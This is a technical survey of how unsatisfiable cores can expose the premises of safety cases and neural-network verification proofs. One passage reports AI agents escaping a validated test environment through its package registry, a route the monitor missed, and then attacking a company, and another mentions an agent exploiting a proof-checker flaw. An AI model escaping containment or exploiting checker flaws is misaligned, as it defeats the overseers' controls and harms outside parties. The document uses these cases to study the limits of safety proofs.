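The reviewers in Rushby's example also doubt R9, because the earlier system may have worked in a different context. With the defeaters for R7 and R9 both on, the proof fails. The developers reply that each line of argument has flaws but the two together are enough, which safety engineers call a multi-legged case. The reviewers accept this and add a premise that either defeater may be on, but not both. The proof then succeeds again.

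A restriction on the defeaters preserves the proof exactly when it stops the defeaters in any correction set from all being on at once. The new premise does this for {R7, R9}, and the other defeaters are still off, so the proof still holds. If the solver may no longer assume R7 or R9 outright, the only minimal core is R1 to R5, R8 and the new premise.

The new premise is strong because it rules out both legs being wrong. The developers defend it by saying that the two legs are independent, but independence only makes it less likely that both are wrong.

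Rushby also wants software to check that the premises in force don't contradict each other. By monotonicity, if the premises are consistent with every defeater off, they are consistent under every other setting. But a file may contain rival premises that reviewers want to try one at a time. For example, Rushby replaces the original premise that H1, H2 and H3 were all the hazards when he adds H23. If he had kept both lists in force, the proof would have been vacuous.

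### Deductive or inductive reasoning

Core extraction needs deductive steps, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Many steps in real safety cases are weaker. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives a typical example: the engineers searched for hazards adequately and dealt with all those they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. An accident caused by an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion even if both premises were true. Safety engineers call this kind of argument inductive, though it is unrelated to the proofs by induction used in model checking.

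*On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) argues that every reasoning step should be deductive and that all doubt should concern the evidence. People judge whether the evidence for a basic claim is strong enough to accept it as a premise, and the remaining claims follow from the premises by ordinary logic. Reviewers can then check each step separately by asking whether the sub-claims imply the claim. An inductive step leaves a gap, and if reviewers rely on something elsewhere in the case to fill it, they can't check the step by itself.

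Rushby also argues that nobody can measure the gap. Either some unstated assumption would close it, or the step is a fallacy. If the engineers know the assumption, they should write it down, and if they don't, they can't say how much doubt it creates. This seems too strong, because a company could estimate how often its past hazard analyses missed something without knowing what the latest one missed.

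Graydon points out that the hazard argument becomes deductive if the engineers assume that they have identified every hazard, but says that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Rushby agrees that the argument as a whole remains inductive, because the evidence for its premises is never conclusive. They disagree mainly about whether moving the doubt into a premise is worthwhile. It is worthwhile for core extraction, because a core can include the premise "these are all the hazards" but can't include a gap between premises and conclusion.

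The drawback is that engineers must state premises stronger than their evidence supports. Rushby concedes that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to write, and suspects they will be easier to write for the correctness of software than for the safety of a whole system. AI makes the problem worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody formally certified. The resulting argument, that the new system is no worse than the old one, relies more on statistical inference than on deduction.

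### Which mistakes a solver can find

Graydon reviewed twenty papers that proposed formalising all or part of a safety or security argument. None supplied substantial evidence that formalisation helped, or even that it addressed a common problem. According to Graydon, only Rushby openly acknowledged that the benefits were still a hypothesis.

A solver can find formal fallacies, which are mistakes in the structure of an argument, such as premises that contradict each other, but not mistakes that depend on what the words mean. In one of Graydon's examples, a program accepts that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the side of a river in the second.

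Graydon also re-examined the study by Greenwell and colleagues, which Rushby had cited in favour of machine checking, and concluded that none of the seven kinds of fallacy they found was strictly formal. The table gives the 45 instances and what a core might add in each case.

| Fallacy | Instances | What a core might show |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The rule linking the reasons to the claim, but not that the rule is bad |
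| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 | Nothing, if one symbol covers both meanings |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | Nothing |
| Red herring | 5 | That the proof doesn't need the irrelevant premise, unless a rule connects it to the claim |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The general rule, but not how few cases support it |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | Nothing, though the proof fails unless somebody has added a rule to make it work |
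| Assuming that a whole shares the properties of its parts | 2 | The rule that makes this assumption |

Cores therefore add something to proof checking, mainly by showing reviewers doubtful rules such as R7, which assumes that protections that work separately also work together. But a reviewer still has to recognise that the rule is doubtful. Graydon also warns against giving reviewers only the informal parts of the argument, because some premises look fine until you see how the proof uses them. For instance, a measured execution time may be correct only if nothing interrupts the task.

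Formalisation could also make a system less safe if it stops managers, mechanical engineers or assessors from understanding the argument. Graydon proposed experiments to measure this loss of understanding, along with the time reviewers save and the formal fallacies they miss. Rushby's 2015 paper defends deductive reasoning on principle and doesn't address the survey, so it leaves these questions open.

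### "These are all the hazards"

R5 is in every core of the hazard example, so the analysis correctly identifies it as necessary. The list in the original argument was also in every core, even though it was incomplete. The reviewers found the gap by thinking about how the protection systems could fail together. Rushby says that justifying such a premise would be a major part of a safety case, but that it lies outside the formal proof.

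Engineers can divide the premise into smaller ones, such as "the team followed this hazard-analysis procedure" and "the procedure finds every hazard in systems of this kind". A core would then contain both. Records can support the first, but the second is as hard to establish as the original premise.

The premise can also be missing from the core. Many formal languages let an engineer declare that a type has a fixed set of values. If the engineer declares that the possible hazards are H1, H2 and H3, "every hazard" covers only those three, and no core will include the assumption that the list is complete. Rushby declares severities and integrity levels this way but states the list of hazards as a premise, which is better for dependence analysis.

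In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that a monitor can contain a program only if it covers every way out. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry, a route the monitor didn't cover. Suppose a safety case had listed the known routes and proved that the monitor blocked each one. The proof could have been correct, but every core would have contained the false premise that there were no other routes.

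Kang and Kim list four conditions that any safety proof depends on but doesn't establish: the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. Proof checkers can have flaws, and the developers of the checker Lean recently fixed one that an OpenAI agent had used to prove a contradiction. Stating "the model matches the deployed system" as a premise would at least allow it to appear in a core.

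### Tools for checking safety cases

Several tools now run solvers on safety cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Assurance 2.0, a method that asks writers of a safety case to state doubts explicitly. They break each statement down into an object, a property and an environment. For example, "The ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" applies the property "fit for purpose" to the software of an autonomous drone. The tool turns the case into a logic program and passes it to a reasoner called s(CASP).

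If s(CASP) can derive the top claim, it displays the reasoning. If it can't, the tool has it try to derive the opposite, which shows what is missing. Authors can also write rules for particular mistakes, such as a case that describes the same thing as both safe and hazardous. In the drone example, a rule that every assessment must be complete revealed that the security assessment was incomplete. However, the tool checks completeness only against the authors' list of objects and properties, so it can't detect that a type of assessment is missing if nobody listed it.

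Like a single core, the displayed reasoning shows one way to reach the claim but not the alternatives. Extracting all minimal cores would be harder because s(CASP) can draw conclusions from the absence of information, so its reasoning lacks the monotonicity that standard core algorithms need. A team could avoid this problem by using ordinary logic and giving every premise an explicit switch, as Rushby did in 2013.

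In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and colleagues now treat a defeater as a claim with its own supporting argument, which reviewers can confirm or refute. Until reviewers refute the defeater, the claim it challenges and everything above that claim count as "unsupported" rather than false, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Their rules for logical validity require only that an item of evidence is present, and people judge its quality. They also say that calculation can't determine which part of a challenged case the engineers should change. Correction sets would list the possible changes but wouldn't show which one is right.

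*Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) describes a tool that works much more like the braking example. It checks each step with a refutation query and reports a counterexample if the step fails. Selector variables would let the same query return a core whenever a step succeeds. Combining the cores from each step would give a set of premises that is enough to prove the top claim. The set would not always be minimal, because a premise used in one branch may also prove a sub-claim in another.

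One of their cases concerns a warehouse robot that must stop before an obstacle without letting its load slide off. It detects obstacles at 3 m, travels at no more than 1 m/s, reacts in under 0.1 s, and decelerates at between 0.18 and 0.5 m/s². It therefore needs less than 0.1 + 1²/(2 × 0.18) ≈ 2.88 m to stop. The proof that it won't hit the obstacle uses the lower limit on deceleration, and the proof that the load stays in place uses the upper limit. A core for the combined claim would contain both limits and the 3 m detection distance, which, like A3, is just a number used in place of a sensor.

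Chen and colleagues say that Trusta revealed subtle problems in industrial cases that people had overlooked, and Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from assessors. Neither is the kind of controlled comparison that Graydon asked for.

### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have asked language models to do it. Chen and colleagues list GPT-3.5's translations of twenty statements from the robot case. The model failed on five statements, including "the goods on the shelf will not slide", because they contained no explicit numbers or relations, so people had to write those formulas. Most of the other translations were logically sound but often used the wrong variable names. For example, the robot's speed was "trolley_speed" in the speed limit and "rate" in the equation for stopping distance. A solver would treat these as unrelated quantities,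 so the speed limit would have no effect on the stopping distance until someone corrected the names.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a solver still can't check whether a formula matches the sentence it came from. Cores can help with some errors. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) used two open-weight models to translate 77 constraint puzzles, such as timetables and seating plans, into logic programs. When a program had no solution, the system used deletion to find a minimal core of the model's constraints. It then prompted the model to correct any constraint in the core that misrepresented the puzzle, or to leave the program unchanged if the puzzle really had no solution.

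For comparison, Sarkar ran the same system with only the solver's message that it had found no solution. Fourteen of the puzzles were impossible. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced false solutions to 11 of them with the bare message and to only one with the core. One puzzle was to colour four points, each connected to all the others, using three colours so that no connected points matched. After the bare message, the model weakened the rule about connected points and returned an invalid colouring. When given the core, which identified this rule as the source of the conflict, it kept the rule and correctly reported that there was no solution.

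The stronger of the two models, Gemma 4, produced no false solutions with either kind of feedback, and its overall accuracy barely differed, at 89.6% with cores and 88.3% without. Cores may matter little for the best current models. They also didn't solve the hardest translation problem. The scheduling puzzles required Gemma 4 to count workers across shifts. It never translated them correctly without repair, and core feedback raised its accuracy on them only to a third.

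Sarkar's method can't be transferred directly to a safety proof, because "unsatisfiable" there means that the claim follows from the premises. In a puzzle, an invented constraint can make the program unsatisfiable, which triggers a repair, but a missing constraint may let the solver return a wrong answer without warning. In a safety proof, a missing or weakened premise tends to make the proof fail, which prompts the engineers to investigate, but an invented or exaggerated premise can make the proof succeed, and then nobody has an obvious reason to look for the mistake. Core-guided repair therefore suits the separate consistency check, where "unsatisfiable" does indicate a problem. A system that applied it to the proof itself would ask the model to repair premises because they proved the claim.

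### How a mistranslation changes the core

The braking argument shows how different errors affect the result. Each row of this table changes one formula and leaves the others alone.

| Mistranslation | Result | Minimal cores |
|---|---|---|
| A1 limits a variable that the stopping formula doesn't use | Proof fails | None |
| A3 gives the camera's range under the wrong variable name | Proof succeeds | {A1, A2, A4, A5} |
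| A3 drops the word "usually" from a statement about the camera | Proof succeeds | {A1, A2, A3, A4} and {A1, A2, A4, A5} |
| A5 gives the radar's range as 350 m and not 35 m | Proof succeeds | {A1, A2, A3, A4} and {A1, A2, A4, A5} |
| The claim says that the car stops within 50 m of detecting the obstacle | Proof succeeds | {A1, A2, A4} |

The error in A1 is easy to notice because the solver returns a counterexample with a car travelling too fast. The wrong name in A3 is harder to notice because the radar still supports the proof. The camera looks unused and the radar looks necessary, although the original argument allowed either. An engineer who knew the camera was meant as a backup could notice that it was missing from every core. In the last row, the missing sensors show that something is wrong with the claim.

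The cores don't reveal the missing "usually" or the extra zero. A core shows which formulas the proof uses, and the two faulty ones are still in the right place in the argument. Somebody has to compare the formulas with the original text. Cores can speed this up by showing which formulas to read first, but the team should also read those outside every core, since a wrong variable name may be the only reason a premise looks unused.

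### The premises of an AI safety case

Many safety cases for advanced AI argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* mentions a published template for arguing that a model can't carry out harmful cyber operations. A much simplified argument of this type, written here for illustration, claims that a model can't enable a serious cyberattack and has four premises:

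| Label | Premise | Can a formula capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Enabling an attack would require the model to complete at least one of twenty listed tasks. | Only as a bare assertion that the list is complete |
| M2 | If the tested model can complete a task, it will do so during testing. | Only as a bare assertion about its abilities |
| M3 | The model completed none of the tasks during testing. | Yes, as twenty recorded results |
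| M4 | The deployed model can do nothing that the tested model can't. | Partly, by comparing files and settings |

The argument is deductive. If the deployed model could enable an attack, M1 implies that it could complete a listed task. M4 then implies that the tested model could too, and M2 implies that it would have done so during testing, which contradicts M3. The four premises together form the only minimal core, and each premise is a correction set by itself.

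Formalisation helps here by making M2 explicit, whereas an informal argument might skip it and go straight from the test results to the claim. But a solver can examine the content of only M3 and part of M4. M1 has the same problem as the list of hazards. M2 is doubtful because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes, AI developers discover abilities after training, and a model's behaviour varies with its prompts. M4 may stop being true if another company supplies the model and updates it without notice.

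Core extraction would reveal more if the safety case included another line of defence. Suppose the developers add a premise, M5, that a monitor blocks every attempt to use the model for an attack. M5 is then a minimal core by itself, and each correction set pairs M5 with one of the other four premises. The developers could therefore be wrong about the model's abilities and still have a proof, provided the monitor works as assumed.

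A search found no published studies that extract cores from a complete safety case for an AI system. The closest work either extracts cores from system models, programs and puzzles, or uses solvers to check safety cases in other ways. So nobody seems to have measured how many of the premises in a real AI safety case a core would contain, or tested whether seeing the core would help reviewers find mistakes.

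## Cores when the neural network itself is written into the proof

In the braking argument, A3 represents the whole camera network. But the network's weights determine exactly what it computes, so engineers can translate them into formulas, add these to the solver's query and compute cores as usual. They still have to write their own claim about what the network *should* do, because the weights don't specify that.

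### From weights to constraints

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Most of the networks below use ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The weights are set during training and constant afterwards, so a solver can treat each neuron as an equation.

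Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, build the query from four kinds of constraint:

- The input region sets a lowest and a highest value for each input.
- The linear layers give an equation for each neuron's sum, z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.
- Each ReLU becomes a choice. Either z ≥ 0 and the neuron's output h equals z, or z < 0 and h = 0.
- The negated property requires the outputs to break the claim.

As before, "unsat" means that the claim holds, in this case for every input in the region.

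A neuron has two phases: it is active if its sum z ≥ 0 and inactive if z < 0. Once the solver has chosen a phase for every neuron, only linear inequalities remain, which it can check quickly. But n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of phases, so verifiers (solvers specialised for networks) try to avoid choosing. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier can replace the choice with three inequalities on z and the neuron's output h: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). On a graph of h against z, these describe a triangle that contains both pieces of the ReLU and the space between them.

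Any solution of the exact query also satisfies this relaxed one. Li and Li prove that a core of the relaxed query is therefore also a core of the exact query. But a counterexample to the relaxed query may be false, because it may lie between the arms, where the real network's values never fall.

### A network with two neurons

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, and two hidden neurons. To let it stand in for the camera, call its two outputs the scores for "obstacle" and "clear road":

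- h₁ = ReLU(p + q)
- h₂ = ReLU(p − q)
- obstacle = h₁ + h₂
- clear = h₁ − h₂

The input p ranges from 0 to 0.7 and q from 0.2 to 0.5. For an image with p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, the neurons output 0.9 and 0.5. The scores are 1.4 for "obstacle" and 0.4 for "clear", so the network reports an obstacle.

Which input values does that report depend on? The claim is that the obstacle score is higher than the clear score. Its negation is h₁ − h₂ ≥ h₁ + h₂, which simplifies to h₂ ≤ 0. The assumptions are p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, and everything else is background. Deletion takes two queries:

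1. Without q = 0.2, q can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, so p − q is at least 0.2. The second neuron can't be inactive, and if it is active, h₂ is at least 0.2, which contradicts h₂ ≤ 0. The answer is "unsat", so the program drops this assumption.
2. Without p = 0.7 as well, p could be 0 and q could be 0.2. Both scores are then 0.2, and a tie breaks the claim. The answer is "sat", so the program keeps p = 0.7.

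The minimal core is {p = 0.7}. When p = 0.7, the network reports an obstacle for every value of q in its range.

### Cores of input features

A set like {p = 0.7} is called an abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the network's answer whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) proposes computing these explanations for neural networks by deletion, with one query for each input.

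Their networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 inputs, the average explanation contained between 28.5% and 86.7% of the inputs, depending on the dataset, and usually took less than a second to compute. They also trained networks to tell two digits apart in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. For these networks, an explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained 64% of the pixels. These times are for a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which represents each neuron's phase as a variable that is 0 or 1. The SMT solvers they tried could not compute an explanation for any MNIST image within an hour.

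With so many pixels, the explanation depends heavily on the order in which the program tries to delete them. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave quite a different explanation of the same digit. Both explanations are minimal, but Ignatiev and colleagues admit that the first gives no reasonable hint of why the network chose its answer.

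*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search for larger networks by merging neurons that behave alike, which makes a smaller network whose outputs are ranges. The ranges always contain the original network's outputs, so pixels that guarantee the answer in the small network also guarantee it in the original. But pixels that are enough for the original may not be enough for the small network, so an explanation that is minimal for the small network may contain pixels the original doesn't need. When the small network isn't detailed enough to determine whether a pixel is needed, the program separates some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut the average time to explain an MNIST image from 208 to 122 seconds, and a German traffic sign from 6.5 to 2.8 hours.

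Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two tools that look for sufficient pixels by sampling, without proving that the pixels are sufficient. At most a quarter of their explanations on any dataset were sufficient, and on small colour photographs the figures were 3% and 0%. A reviewer should therefore not treat the output of such a tool as a core.

An abductive explanation describes one answer to one image, and it exists even when the answer is wrong, such as when a network reports an obstacle on an empty road. For a safety reviewer, explanations are most useful for exposing bad reasons. If the sky pixels are enough for the network to report an obstacle, whatever the other pixels show, then it would still report one with the obstacle painted out. This is a fault even if other minimal explanations look sensible. An explanation consisting of the obstacle's own pixels is less informative,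 because the sky pixels might also have been enough.

### Cores of neurons

Engineers train a network because they can't write down a precise definition of, say, a handwritten zero, but they need a definition to verify the network. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the network's own neurons to define it.

The specification is an activation pattern, which requires some neurons to be active and others inactive, and leaves the rest free. The initial pattern for the digit 0 fixes each neuron that is in the same phase, active or inactive, for at least 99% of the training images of that digit. The verifier Marabou then checks that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 0. Deletion then tests whether each neuron can be freed, one at a time. Freeing a neuron can only let more inputs fit the pattern, so monotonicity holds and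 one pass is enough.

In the two-neuron network, the pattern "the second neuron's output is positive" is sufficient by itself. The obstacle score exceeds the clear score by 2h₂, so the first neuron doesn't matter. This pattern covers every input with p > q, far more than the inputs close to one image.

Geng and colleagues used a breast tumour classifier with four layers of 32 neurons and an MNIST digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons.

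| Class | Neurons in first pattern | Neurons after deletion | Test data with first pattern | Test data with minimal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, label 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Tumour, label 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The pattern for the digit 0 took 751 calls to the verifier. Freeing random groups of neurons took only 33 calls but left 532 neurons in the pattern. Geng and colleagues accept a pattern if it guarantees the class either for all inputs or only for those close to a reference image. In the second case, the percentages in the table overstate what the proof covers.

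They also use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. If a misclassified input fits a pattern, the pattern is not sufficient. So every sufficient pattern must fix at least one neuron to a phase it doesn't have on the misclassified input. This is the hitting-set duality again, and it narrows the search with little computation because finding adversarial examples doesn't require a verifier.

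The proof establishes that an image with the pattern gets the label "0". A safety case would also need to show that images of real zeros have the pattern, and the only evidence for this is the 98.8% of test images that do. The engineers could have used the same images to measure how often the network recognises a zero, without any proof. They therefore still depend on test images to show that the network works on real zeros, although the pattern may help because software can check for it on every image while the system runs.

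Geng and colleagues tried this idea on VGG-19, an image classifier too large for them to verify, using patterns estimated from adversarial examples. The patterns rejected every adversarial image in their test. But each pattern fitted only about 40% of the ordinary training images of its class, so a monitor based on it would also flag most ordinary images.

### Cores of lemmas

A core can also be drawn from the steps of the verifier's proof. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues point out in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) that verifiers may contain bugs and usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Some verifiers therefore record a proof that a separate program can check. At the end of each branch of the search, the proof combines linear constraints into a weighted sum that cannot be satisfied. It also includes lemmas, which are tighter limits on neurons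 that the verifier derived during the search. Verifiers store every lemma in case it is needed later, so the proofs become very large.

Their example is a small network with the output y = h₂ + 2h₃, where h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons. The verifier has to show that y cannot be −1 or less. It learns one lemma about each neuron: h₂ is at most 0, and the sum entering the other neuron is at most 0. It then finds a weighted sum that must equal 0 according to the network's equations but is at most −2 according to the limits on the variables. The minimiser makes two checks:

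- It looks at which limits the weighted sum uses. The lemma about h₂ isn't among them, so the minimiser drops it.
- It works out how much the other lemma contributes. Without that lemma, the weighted sum is at most −1, which is still a contradiction, so the minimiser drops this lemma too.

A person can now see why the claim is true. ReLU outputs are never negative, so y can't be negative either. This reasoning doesn't use the limits on the inputs, so the claim holds for every possible input.

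Real proofs remain hard to read even after minimisation. Isac and colleagues tested ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The average proof shrank from 302,021 steps to 52,890. Across six sets of networks, their best method removed between 37% and 82% of the steps and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. Each step used as few lemmas as possible, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest proof overall. Without minimisation, the verifier ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 properties. When it only removed unused lemmas, it never ran out of memory and proved 107.

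A safety team gets a proof that is practical to check independently, but not a list of assumptions to investigate. Every lemma follows from the weights and the input region, so none can be false if those are correct.

### Reusing conflicts

As a verifier searches, it finds combinations of phases that are impossible under the current query. Each such conflict is a core whose members are phases. In the two-neuron network with p = 0.7, "the second neuron is active" is a conflict by itself, and so is "the second neuron is inactive." Together they rule out every case, so the verifier can complete the proof without checking the first neuron's phase.

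Engineers often run a series of similar queries on one network, for example to find how far an input can change before the output changes. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the conflicts from each query and reuse them in later ones. They prove that a conflict remains valid if the network is the same and the new query allows no inputs or outputs that the old one excluded. This again follows from monotonicity, because the new query only adds constraints.

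Reusing conflicts made the search for the largest safe change to an MNIST image 1.35 times faster and checks on a spacecraft-docking controller 1.92 times faster. It helped much less with abductive explanations of traffic signs, where only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. For those 70, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

### Checking a compressed network

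Developers often compress a network to fit it on a small device. Quantisation rounds the weights, and pruning removes connections or neurons. Either can invalidate the conflicts found in the original network. In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li save some of the work of verifying the compressed network by reducing each of these conflicts to a minimal core, then checking whether it is still a core in the compressed network. If it isn't, the solver searches the cases that the core used to rule out.

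The two-neuron network shows what can happen. The table changes the second neuron and keeps p = 0.7.

| Change to the second neuron | Range of its sum | Do both cores survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on q goes from −1 to −1.2 | 0.1 to 0.46 | Yes |
| Weight on q goes from −1 to −1.5 | −0.05 to 0.4 | No |
| Connection from q removed | 0.7 | Yes |
| Connection from p removed | −0.5 to −0.2 | No |

In both rows marked "No", the neuron's output can be zero, so the scores can tie and the claim is false. In larger networks, an old core can fail even though the claim remains true, because there may be no counterexample in the other phases that the solver then has to consider.

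Li and Li quantised the ACAS Xu networks and measured what share of each proof's cores survived. For 17.4% of the proofs, every core survived. For another 76.8%, at least 95% of the cores did, and no proof lost more than 10%. On average, verification was about 14 times faster than starting from scratch.

Fewer cores survived pruning. Li and Li trained eight MNIST networks, from two layers of 10 neurons up to two layers of 100, and removed a fifth of the connections from each. At least 80% of the cores survived in just under half of the cases, but at most 20% survived in a sixth of them. The average speed-up was about ninefold, although three cases became much slower because the old cores misdirected the search.

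A safety team can rely on the result for the compressed network because the solver has rechecked every reused core. Equal accuracy on test data would not justify carrying over the old proof from one network to the other.

### When "not proved" doesn't mean "false"

Network verifiers often can't decide a query, either because they relax it or because they run out of time. Gomes and colleagues show how this happens with Box, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. Box is fast, but it ignores that two neurons may depend on the same input.

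Suppose q in the two-neuron network could go up to 0.65. With p = 0.7, p − q is still at least 0.05, so the network always reports an obstacle. Box gives ranges of 0.9 to 1.35 for h₁ and 0.05 to 0.5 for h₂. It then puts the obstacle score between 0.95 and 1.85 and the clear score between 0.4 and 1.3. The score ranges overlap, so Box can't prove the claim without fixing q. A program that relied only on Box would return the core {p = 0.7, q = 0.2}. This core is minimal relative to Box, which needs both members to prove the claim, but it isn't actually minimal because p = 0.7 is enough.

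Gomes and colleagues avoid this problem by using Box first and an exact solver only when Box fails, so their explanations are minimal. On a digit-recognition network with six layers of 12 neurons, this cut the total time for 180 images from 3,505 to 376 seconds. The extra step slowed the process on some of the smallest networks. None of the networks had more than 16 neurons in a layer.

On larger networks, even exact methods need a time limit. Geng and colleagues kept a neuron in the pattern if the verifier hadn't decided within five minutes, and Elsaleh and colleagues treat a timeout as a counterexample. The remaining set is still sufficient but, as with inductive validity cores, nobody can tell which of its members are needed. Timeouts also undermine the guarantee that one pass of deletion is enough, since a verifier may time out on an easy query and later prove a harder one.

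De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, make the distinction explicit. Their "verifier-optimal" explanations sort the inputs into three groups:

- Invariants can vary, and the verifier has proved that the answer stays the same.
- Counterfactuals are inputs for which the verifier found a change that alters the answer.
- Unknowns are inputs for which it ran out of time.

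The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, which are the inputs whose queries timed out. The usual method fixes an input after a timeout, but this one lets the unknowns vary in later queries, so the verifier can search a larger space for counterexamples.

De Palma and colleagues compared the two methods on a network with about 25,000 ReLUs and one with about 230,000, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The table gives per-image averages over 10 images for the smaller network and three for the larger. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

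| Network and images | Usual method: inputs | Usual method: minutes | New method: counterfactuals | New method: unknowns | New method: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 248 | 45 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| 25,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 461 | 150 | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 452 | 239 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 731 | 425 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

With the usual method, the verifier never found a counterexample. Every input in the explanations it produced was included because the verifier timed out, so the explanations gave no evidence that any particular input was needed.

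A measurement can be labelled a counterfactual even when the explanation doesn't need it, though. In an example with nine medical measurements, the usual method returned the sixth, seventh and ninth, having proved that the eighth could vary as long as those three stayed fixed. The new method timed out on the seventh, let it vary, and then found a counterexample involving the eighth. This counterexample shows only that fixing the sixth and ninth would not be enough, but the method returned all four measurements and labelled the eighth a counterfactual. Because the verifier had already shown that the sixth, seventh and ninth were enough, this explanation isn't minimal even relative to the verifier, although De Palma and colleagues' definition requires it to be.

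The same labels would be useful for any core in a safety case. If a team reports a core of 40 assumptions, reviewers should know how many have a counterexample showing that the proof fails without them, and how many the solver couldn't decide about.

### What a safety case can use

Size is the most obvious limit. De Palma and colleagues report that earlier work had computed truly minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their results cover much larger networks, but researchers had trained the 230,000-ReLU network to make its robustness easier to prove. An ordinary network of that size would probably be harder. Large language models have billions of weights and include operations that ReLU-style case splitting can't represent exactly, so these experiments are far from covering them.

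A faster verifier would not make the claims themselves any broader. Most of these proofs show that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Geng and colleagues checked how much of MNIST such claims cover, using the largest change allowed in the annual competition for network verifiers. The regions around their reference images contained none of the test images. These proofs therefore cover slight variations of images the engineers already have, whereas A3 covers every scene with an obstacle. Nobody has a formula that picks out the images of such scenes.

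ACAS Xu is a better case because its inputs are physical quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. Engineers can describe a dangerous situation directly as a range of distances and speeds, and the proof covers every input in that range. The method therefore suits small networks that take measured quantities as input much better than networks that take images.

Even then, the core's members may not be assumptions that anyone would state in a safety case. A pixel value is a fact about one picture, and a neuron's phase follows from the input and the weights. The assumptions that could be false are mostly in the background: that the deployed network has these weights, that its rounding errors don't matter, and that its inputs stay within the region. No core can include them unless engineers give them selector variables.

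The limits of the input region are good candidates for selectors. In the two-neuron network with p = 0.7, the proof needs the upper limit on q but not the lower limit, because a larger q could make the two scores equal. For ACAS Xu, such a core could show that a property depends on the aircraft's distance but not on its speed. Reviewers could then compare the limits in the core with what the aircraft will encounter.

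Cores also go out of date when developers retrain the network. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks separately on the same voting records of members of the US Congress, then explained how each classified the same politician. The explanations contained between three and five of the 16 votes. Elsaleh and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to a retrained network, and Li and Li tested compression but not retraining, which can change the weights much more. A safety case that uses a core from inside a network should therefore identify the exact version of the weights, and the team should recompute the core whenever the weights change.

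## Replacing an unspecified component by an assumption about its outputs

Instead of encoding a network's weights, the engineers can leave the network out of the query. They state a condition on its outputs, prove that the rest of the system is safe under that condition, and check separately whether the network meets it. The braking argument already works this way, with A3 in place of the camera network.

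### The assume-guarantee rule

This approach is called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits it to Pnueli, who wanted to check large systems one component at a time. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest form of the rule. Split the system into a conventional part M₁ and a learned part M₂, and let H be the component assumption. The claim P then follows from two obligations:

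- M₁ satisfies P whenever it is part of a system in which H holds.
- M₂ satisfies H.

In the braking example, M₁ is the controller, the brakes and the motion of the car. M₂ is the network, the camera and everything that affects the camera's images, such as rain or a low sun. H is A3.

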